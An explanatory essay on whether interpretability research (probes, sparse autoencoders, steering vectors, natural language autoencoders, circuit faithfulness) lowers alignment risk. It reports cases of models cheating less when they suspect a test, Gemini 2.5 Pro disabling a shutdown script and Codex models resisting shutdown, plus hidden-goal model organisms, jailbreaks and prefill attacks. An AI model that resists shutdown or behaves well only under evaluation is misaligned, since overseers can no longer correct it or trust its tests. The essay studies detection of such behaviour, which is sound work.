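# What Counts as Interpretability Progress That Reduces Alignment Risk

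## How looking inside a model could lower risk

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or control what it does. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A training process adjusts billions of numbers in such a model until its output is good. Developers do not write the rules it follows, and nobody can say in much detail how it produces that output.

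Many researchers study interpretability because of alignment risk, the chance that an AI system causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If developers could look inside a model and find such an aim, or find signs of deception, they could act before the harm occurred. The field has clearly made discoveries, but it is much less clear whether they have made AI any safer. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who are interpretability researchers themselves, report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* mounting concern that much of the work has had little practical effect.

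### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for each token. Each list is an activation and holds a great deal of information, but a person can't read that information just by looking at the numbers.

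White-box tools use a model's weights or activations, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs, as when a tester asks questions and grades the answers. Five white-box tools matter most for what follows.

A linear probe computes a score for one property, such as deception, from a model's activation. Researchers collect activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive and fit a weighted sum, *score = w · a + b*, where *a* is the activation. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it detects only the property it was trained on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a probe's accuracy shows only a correlation. The model may not use the information the probe detects.

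A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary: *a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where nearly all of the *f*s are zero. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so an SAE can find things that nobody was looking for. Someone then has to label each feature by studying the texts that activate it, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as the slowest stage and a less reliable one.

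Steering vectors change a model's activations, whereas probes and SAEs only read them. A steering vector is a list of numbers, the same length as an activation, that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. They often compute it by taking the average activation on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. If the behaviour shifts as predicted, that is some evidence that the vector's direction affects the output and is not merely correlated with it.

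An activation oracle is a second language model that takes in the first model's activations and a question in plain English, then answers the question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a trial on a model trained to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers fed the model's activations to the oracle and asked for the secret word. The Taboo player is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, in this case keeping a secret, so that researchers can test whether their methods detect it. On three of four tasks of this kind, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method. The worry is that an oracle can make its own inferences. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without ever concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion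 itself and report it as the model's.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The first turns an activation into a passage of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards passages that allow a close rebuild, so nobody has to supply correct answers, but nothing in the objective requires the English to be true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the passages usually get the theme right and often invent the details. For example, given a text about a dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions.

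Even so, the passages contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on facts that a model does not readily state, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each question in 32 wordings. The model answered more accurately for almost every wording when given NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the document itself.

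### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

Watching what a model does, the alternative to looking inside it, works well enough for most faults but badly for a model that behaves well only when it is under test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a tester who had only the 7% figure would think Fable 5.2 much more honest than it was.

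The error can also run the other way. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured, rightly or wrongly, shifted the results a lot. (The line in peralice's experiment did name what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect.)

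*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model can tell tests from real use, no finite set of behavioural tests can, even in principle, separate an aligned model from one that only acts aligned during tests. Verifying alignment would therefore require some access to the model's internals. The argument seems right, but it leaves open whether today's white-box tools can tell these two kinds of model apart, and it is weaker where testers can make a test look just like real use.

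### From a finding to a better outcome

A finding from an interpretability tool lowers risk only if someone in a position to act believes it, a decision changes because of it, and the outcome is better than it would otherwise have been. Orgad and colleagues include the changed decision in their definition of success, which requires a human decision "that would not have been taken otherwise".

Radiologists have had this problem for longer. In 1991 Fryback and Thornbury proposed a scale for judging medical scans, with six levels: a clear image, an accurate reading, a changed diagnosis, a changed treatment, a better result for the patient and a benefit to society. Each level is necessary for the next but doesn't guarantee it. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) applies this scale to current practice.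 Waite and colleagues note that a superb MRI for back pain that didn't call for one is worth less than a poor CT of a patient who may well be bleeding into the brain, because only the CT is likely to change the treatment. They also cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38% of CT scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. The findings from those scans changed the care of 2.2% of the patients who had them.

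Research on both medical tests and interpretability tends to stay at the lower levels of evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that the trials makers of laboratory tests run for regulators mostly cover technical quality and accuracy, and that the bodies that pay for the tests may want more than that. In interpretability, Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It tracked how closely an SAE's reconstruction matched the original activation for a given number of features, which is roughly the equivalent of image quality in a medical scan. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team concluded that it had learned little from better scores about what SAEs could do.

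An interpretability finding can also reveal a problem without showing how much it matters. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a white-box review classified 43% of the transcripts as cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader who accepts the 43% figure still does not know how far to discount the audit's favourable results.

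### Four routes, and where they break

Auditing before release is the oldest of the proposed routes. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes it as a mulligan, in which developers inspect the trained model and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. Hubinger added that this requires a model that is not actively trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the case people worry about most. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), rejected auditing for deception as a reason to do the research and observed that interpretability had mostly explained behaviour after the fact. The pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence against his view, since a steering vector raised measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%.

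Probes have an advantage for monitoring a model while people use it, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In a companion post to its pragmatic vision, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to slower checks. An NLA could not do this job because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. The weak point of monitoring is false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every harmful action, and reviewers may stop taking the alarms seriously.

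A third use is to repair training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA passages suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Once the cause is known, the repair is ordinary data work. Repair is harder when developers act on the internals directly, for instance by blocking an unwanted concept during training. Google DeepMind's team warns that enough training pressure breaks any such intervention, and that "just get better data" is a very strong alternative. Hubinger's post had already raised the further danger that a model trained to look good through an interpretability tool may learn to appear good without being so.

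The last route is to provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This route is the most demanding because the argument may need to show that something is absent. The Google DeepMind team thinks completeness and precision are weaknesses of interpretability, and it does not aim to prove that a model is aligned. It prefers to examine a single bad action and determine whether the model was scheming or confused.

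### A rough calculation

The links can go into a simple formula. It is an illustration with no source in the literature:

*risk removed = (chance a flaw is present × added chance of catching it × chance it is then fixed) − risk added by false reassurance*

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. Black-box testing alone would catch the flaw 40% of the time, and testing with the new tool would catch it 60% of the time, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the developer properly fixes half of the flaws it catches, and that in the other half it runs out of time or makes a repair that hides the symptom and leaves the cause. The tool then lowers the chance of releasing a model with the flaw by 10% × 20 points × 50%, or 1 percentage point, which on average means one fewer flawed model in a hundred such releases. Alignment risk falls by less than that,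 since not every released flaw leads to serious harm.

Suppose the tool usually finds nothing, and this reassures the team enough to drop a slow manual test that had been adding 10 points. Dropping the test loses 10% × 10 points × 50%, or half a percentage point, which is half of the tool's gain. If the manual test had added more than 20 points, the tool would have made things worse.

An elegant discovery can score zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that Claude Opus 4.6, partway through a rhyming couplet, already represents the word "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. By editing the NLA's text to be about a mouse and steering with the difference, they changed the rhyme about half the time. This result adds no chance of catching a dangerous flaw, so its score is 10% × 0 × 50% = 0. It does give a reason to trust NLAs a little more, which could raise the uplift in a later audit. Orgad and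 colleagues do not ask every paper to have an immediate use. They cite David Bau's case for curiosity-driven research, on the ground that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

Few measured values exist for the formula. In one Anthropic test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model organism. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, an uplift of roughly ten points. The test measures only this uplift, which is the formula's middle factor. The researchers had planted the flaw, so it was certain to be present, and nobody had to decide what to do about it.

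Anyone who proposes a standard of success for interpretability therefore has to answer four questions, which overlap heavily with the criteria that Orgad and colleagues set out. Does the method beat simpler ones, such as asking the model directly? If not, it provides no uplift. Is the explanation true of the model, or merely plausible? Does the result carry over from model organisms to the models people use, and to more capable future models? And does it change anyone's decisions?

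## Beating simpler methods on a task that matters

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets out a research standard in which beating simpler methods is central. Under this standard, researchers pick a task connected to a safety goal, measure how well they do on it, and try the simplest methods before developing new ones.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

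The team calls the real goal of a project its North Star. One example is detecting deception in future AI systems. Researchers can't measure progress on that directly because those systems don't exist yet, so they need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. For deception, the team suggests trying to catch models lying in situations that arise naturally, such as when someone asks a model whether it faked its test results.

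The team considers a task a good proxy if succeeding at it would convince you that you had made progress towards the North Star. It has doubts about its own deception example on these grounds. Before anyone can score a lie detector, someone has to find natural cases and establish that they really involve deception, and the team thinks it would be reasonable to hold off on lie detection until better cases turn up.

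Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argues in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers fool themselves easily, and that an objective task helps them notice when an insight is false. He adds that a true insight can still be useless, so the task also has to be relevant to something that matters.

The team credits Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris, Jacob Steinhardt and several others with making similar points earlier. In 2023, Casper argued in a series of posts on interpretability for engineers that researchers should judge their tools by whether they help with practical problems.

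### Trying the easy methods first

The team calls its practice of trying the simplest methods first "method minimalism". That usually means prompting the model differently or reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Linear probes and steering vectors also count as simple, as do prefill attacks, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Researchers should use more complicated methods only when these fail.

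The team's example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted being shut down. While working through maths problems at a command line, the model learned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. It could edit the shutdown script, and it sometimes disabled the script even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

The team read Gemini's chain of thought and found a mundane explanation for what looks like self-preservation. The model had two instructions that it could not both follow, and it sometimes put the maths first. To test this, the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini then complied every time. The team ended the investigation there, without needing to examine the model's activations.

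Palisade, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The Google DeepMind team could only speculate about the reason, because it had no access to those models' internals. A white-box tool might be more useful than simpler methods in cases like this, where an unclear prompt isn't enough to explain the behaviour.

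### What happened to sparse autoencoders

The standard came partly from the team's disappointment with its own work on SAEs. The team could not tell from better reconstruction scores how low the error had to fall before an SAE became useful, so it began testing SAEs on tasks that people would care about even if they had never heard of interpretability.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team reported the results in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, while their SAE probes used only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar data, because training examples always contain accidental patterns and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn them.

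To make the test hard, the researchers added jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into answering harmful requests. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by quoting an alarming request and asking only how many words it contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

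The AUROC score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

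Another measurement helps explain the loss. The researchers trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation rather than the activation itself. With the original SAEs, this lowered the probes' scores by less than 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had evidently dropped information that the probes needed mainly on unfamiliar data.

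The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. The researchers cleaned the data, which presumably also helped the ordinary probe that went on to beat the SAEs.

A much larger study came out the same way, which makes it less likely that the single dataset was just a bad fit for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used 113 classification datasets, on subjects from front-page headlines to logical entailment. It tested whether a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data would do better on new examples if SAE probes were among the options. The practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113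 datasets, and the average score on new examples fell slightly.

SAE probes also gave no average advantage when training data was scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, ordinary probes generally did better. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers worked hard enough on a simple alternative. For example, SAE probes seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, but looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest revealed similar problems.

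SAEs also did poorly on other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Farrell and colleagues (2024), who tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing related SAE features at chosen values. Simpler unlearning methods worked better. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and found that SAEs did worse than prompting and other simple methods. Smith and colleagues say that their probing result would not have been enough on its own to change the team's direction, but together with the other failures it led them to make SAE research a lower priority.

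The successes came mostly from discovery. Researchers studying hallucination with SAEs came across features that seemed to mark whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. SAEs have also helped reveal a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The team concluded that SAEs are useful when you don't know what you are looking for, but that if you do, you are better off collecting examples of it and training a probe.

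### What later work changed

The steering result now seems to understate how well SAEs can steer models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that part of the problem was how researchers had labelled the features. They matched features to the topic tags that users add to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On AxBench, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights.

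Jørgensen and Hansen's method still trailed prompting. Prompting is the right comparison for usefulness because a developer who wants a certain behaviour can always write a prompt, though they note that it may seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions. Their method also needs labelled data, and anyone with labelled data could compute an ordinary steering vector instead. They have shown that SAE features control behaviour better than AxBench had suggested, but the case for choosing these features over the alternatives is still weak.

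The tests themselves also had a problem. Researchers usually compare SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests, some of which resemble practical tasks. One test trains a deliberately biased classifier on data in which, say, every doctor is male, deletes the SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked this test using artificial activations generated from a known list of 16,384 features. It compared 35 SAEs trained on those activations with a perfect SAE built from the known features. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 on the bias test.

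At some settings, SAEs also scored lower on the bias test and one other the longer they trained on a real model. Taken at face value, those scores would mean that training made the SAEs worse. The most reliable test Chanin examined used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, so the audit does not undermine their negative result. Even that test was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs, and reconstruction error distinguished them far more cleanly than any other measure. The field therefore has one precise measure that is a poor guide to usefulness, and several more relevant ones that are too noisy to guide small improvements, so some real improvements to SAEs may have gone unnoticed.

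Linear probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies familiar concepts in new combinations, such as A with C when the training data pairs A with B and B with C but never A with C. If the model packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has dimensions, different sets of concepts can produce the same activation, and a linear probe can fail on the new pair. SAEs fail here too. The paper favors sparse coding, which also represents an activation as a sum of a few features but searches for the best few each time, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass. An ordinary probe's 0.999 on one kind of unfamiliar data therefore doesn't guarantee a similar score on another kind.

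### What a lost comparison shows

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probing experiment in the March 2025 report was a poor test of SAEs, because even an SAE that broke every activation into human concepts with nothing left over might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers are more robust when they depend on only a few concepts. A co-author answered that if the case for SAEs is practical, they ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs find the model's real concepts, but better evidence about whether a developer should use them to build a monitor.

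Marks also argued that a linear probe hardly counts as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it finds. On this view, a loss to a probe should lower one's opinion of interpretability as a whole. For alignment risk, the label matters less than the comparison, because an accurate monitor that takes little compute is valuable whatever it is called. But the experiment compared two tools that both use activations, so it doesn't show whether a second model that simply read the prompt would have done as well.

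Marks thinks interpretability might have a real advantage where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might have learned to give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the human believes, and the two are the same in most training examples. His earlier work used a simpler case, a classifier meant to identify people's professions from their biographies that had also learned to rely on gender. With SAE features, the researchers could remove the influence of gender without any examples labelled by gender.

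Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Another participant in the exchange doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. Whether that effort would prevent the problem seems to me the right question to ask of any proposed application, and we can't answer it from the biographies.

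### When the proxy becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. The Google DeepMind team applies this to its own standard. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. The detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

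A benchmark could lead a careful team to choose the wrong lie detector. Suppose 80% of the lies in the benchmark come with an explicit admission. Detector A catches all of those and no others, while detector B catches 60% of lies, with or without an admission. The team keeps A and discards B because A scores higher, 80% to 60%. But against a model that never admits to lying, A would catch nothing and B would still catch 60% of lies.

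The team's remedy is to keep testing the proxy on different data, ask what it would miss, and replace it when it no longer tracks the North Star. This is sensible, but it is hard to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking a goal that concerns models nobody has built. Chanin's audit suggests a partial answer. Tests can include cases where the right result is known in advance, though these catch only the failures somebody thought to look for. For example, a perfect SAE should beat an imperfect one, and a lie detector should catch some lies that come without a confession.

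### Discoveries nobody could have planned

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that reasoning about impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that requiring work to have an impact within ten years would have made things worse.

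Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a related case with the history of lenses. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles, a very useful product. The spyglass followed in 1608, and when Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships, the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been trying to work out whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

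With that correction, the two sides disagree less. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some fraction of the field should do curiosity-driven work, and it allows researchers to explore first and find a proxy task afterwards. But it argues that because many people in the field already prefer basic science, the next researcher to join will probably do more good by being practical. Rohin Shah, another Google DeepMind researcher, added in reply to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

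The objection is stronger against the team's time limit. The team recommends that researchers explore for about two weeks, then check for signs of progress, and extend the time at most once if they haven't found a proxy task. Yet its post describes a project on the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt, in which researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character. That direction suggested concrete tests, such as whether steering with it makes a model harder to jailbreak. The team concedes that starting from a proxy task might have led nowhere. It thinks researchers with unusually good judgement and early access to new models can reasonably set looser limits, but that most others can't.

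### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Another worry is that if interpretability projects must beat prompting on some metric to continue, the ones that continue will be those that score well, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Studying a model's internals takes more work than writing prompts, so a researcher could learn something true about how a model represents a concept and still have to drop the project because a prompt did equally well.

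The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. One such task is a game in which researchers try to discover a goal that someone else has trained into a model. Another is testing a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply, and deleting it does have that effect.

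In a more elaborate case, researchers studied models trained to reason at length. They noticed that these models differed from their predecessors mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. They guessed that the older model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. So they let the older model write the text and used the newer one only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the newer model's performance. Baselines are essential when the contribution is a new method, but the team says a project like this doesn't have to show that its method beats every rival, because its contribution is the explanation.

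This answers much of the worry, but the team also thinks most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are about methods, because facts about today's models may not hold for future ones. Most projects will therefore still have to beat the baselines.

The baselines may also weaken as models improve. A commenter noted that prefill attacks work partly because current models do not check for them, and that more capable models probably will. Comparing these attacks with white-box tools on today's models could therefore favour the wrong method. The commenter suggested training a model organism to know about such attacks and running the comparison on it. A co-author of the post agreed with this approach for testing a specific, narrow prediction, but preferred real models wherever they already show the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with evaluation awareness. The post also suggests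 that researchers can imitate studying a future AI, whose output is too sophisticated for people to judge, by showing a current model's output only to a weaker model and not reading it themselves.

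## Completeness and truth of an explanation

A tool can outperform other tools on a useful task and still give a wrong account of the model. People who want to rely on the account itself need to know how much of the model it covers and whether it is true. An explanation such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation but covers almost nothing, while a detailed story about how a model reaches an answer may cover every step and still be false. Researchers can measure coverage fairly well but truth much less well, so they can easily mistake a high coverage score for evidence that an explanation is true.

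### Measuring coverage

The usual way to measure coverage is to rebuild part of the model from the explanation and check how close the copy comes to the original. For SAEs and NLAs, the standard score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

*FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error of always guessing the mean)*

The error is the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. A tool that always produced the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect copy would have an FVE of 1. If using the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

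FVE counts every part of an activation, whether or not the model uses it. A second score, loss recovered, instead measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

*loss recovered = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the layer removed − original loss)*

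Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0. It rises to 8.0 when researchers remove a layer, but only to 2.3 when they replace the layer with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (8.0 − 2.3) ÷ (8.0 − 2.0) = 5.7 ÷ 6.0, or 95%.

The 95% depends partly on how badly the model does without the layer. If the researchers had replaced the layer's output with something less damaging, such as its average value, the loss might have risen only to 4.0. The same reconstruction would then have scored (4.0 − 2.3) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0), or 85%.

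For safety, the bigger problem is that the score is an average over ordinary text. Suppose a computation matters for only one token in 100,000, such as one that detects a chance to cheat unobserved. If the reconstruction destroyed it completely, and the loss on those tokens rose from 2.0 to 8.0, the average loss would rise by 0.00006 and loss recovered would fall by 0.001 percentage points. If the test text contained no such chances, the score would not change. The missing 5% could therefore be harmless noise, or it could include the computation an auditor was looking for. FVE has the same weakness.

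### Changing the model to test a claim

Coverage scores compare a copy with an original. Researchers can test whether a particular claim is true by changing the part of the model it describes and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic as its example of a proper test. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others and to the answer. The graph showed that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin".

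At that stage the graph was only a hypothesis about how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and put in a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, the swap should not have changed it to Sacramento.

The features in the graph belong to a replacement model, a second network that the researchers trained to imitate Claude and whose parts are easier to read. The graph describes Claude only so far as the two models work in the same way. Matching outputs can't establish that, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The swap helps, since the researchers read the answer "Sacramento" from Claude and not from the replacement. As Šekrst and Geld put it, this reduces the problem without removing it, because the replacement model still supplied the feature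 that the researchers changed. The test is also little evidence that the graph is complete. A model could have a second, direct route from Dallas to Austin and still answer "Sacramento" after a strong enough push towards California. Each graph also covers only one prompt and takes a lot of human work.

Other plausible explanations do less well under the same kind of test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, while adding 30 and 47 does not. The researchers looked for the part of the activation that represents the carry, took its value from the second sum and inserted it into the first. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method at the best layer, the output matched this prediction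 65% of the time on Llama-3.1 8B and 44% of the time on Gemma-2 2B. In the same test, an explanation of where the model holds its chosen answer to easy multiple-choice science questions reached about 99% on both models.

A result of 44% could mean that the models don't add by carrying, or that they do but the method failed to find the right part of the activation. SAE features gave no better results overall than the raw numbers in the activation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark made substantial gains with methods that can pick out a concept even when it does not lie along a straight line. But more flexible methods can also fit a wrong explanation more easily, so a higher score from one of them is somewhat weaker evidence that the explanation is true.

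### Backups and missing parts

Self-repair also complicates tests that remove a component to see whether it matters. When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts often change what they do and make up for some of the loss. A component that is normally responsible for most of a behavior can then look unimportant.

Redundancy can also make a useless component look essential. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network of six components that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Three of the components are enough to reproduce the network's output on every input, and removing any one of the three breaks the match, so all three seem necessary. But two of them always have the same value and cancel out. Removing both at once leaves a single component that still reproduces the whole network. Another pair of components, which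 doesn't include that one, does so too, so two explanations with no component in common can both match the network on every input.

In larger models, researchers look for circuits, sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually drives the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues turn this into a number with the same form as loss recovered:

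*faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything removed) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything removed)*

The score measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer. Researchers "remove" a component by giving it the value it would have had on a contrasting input, such as the same question with a different answer. Setting it to zero could put the model in a state that never occurs in practice, and any failure might then come from that state rather than the component's absence.

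MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and averages its distance from a perfect score of 1. The best possible result is 0, and random circuits get about 0.7. In one task, the model must finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, instead of testing them one by one, scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on this task across four language models. On the hardest science questions, the best score by any method was 0.18, and the gradient method scored 0.37.

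Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method found the right connections as well as whether its circuit behaved correctly. The gradient method again did best, ranking a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This model was different from the other four, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour almost exactly without being quite the right circuit. A slower method that measures the exact effect of each connection did worse than guessing on this test. It was run on fewer examples because it takes so long, but it also tests connections one at a time, which can go wrong, as Hadad and colleagues' toy network shows.

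In the shared task that followed, the most successful circuit-finding entries combined several methods or dropped components whose effects varied widely between examples. Researchers are thus making steady, measurable progress in finding small circuits for short, well-defined tasks, though none of these tasks comes close to involving deception or a hidden aim.

### Stricter standards

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter test of an explanation because the researcher must commit to everything it implies. The researcher specifies which parts of the model matter and what each one represents. If the explanation is right, a part's activations should be interchangeable between any two inputs that have the same value for what that part represents.

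For the sentence about Mary and John, one claim might be that a certain component registers only which name appears twice. To test this, researchers can replace the component's activation with one from a different sentence in which John appears twice, perhaps about a train and a newspaper. For parts that are irrelevant under the explanation, they use activations from random sentences. They make all these swaps together and measure how much of the model's performance remains. If performance drops, some part was carrying information that the explanation left out.

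This is a demanding test of completeness because the explanation has to account for everything the model needs for the task. But the test averages scores over a sample of inputs, so it can miss rare cases, and errors in opposite directions may cancel out. It also requires a precise hypothesis about every relevant part of the model, which is why early applications were to very small models, such as one that checks whether brackets balance.

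A mathematical proof doesn't rely on samples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. They trained 151 tiny one-layer models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

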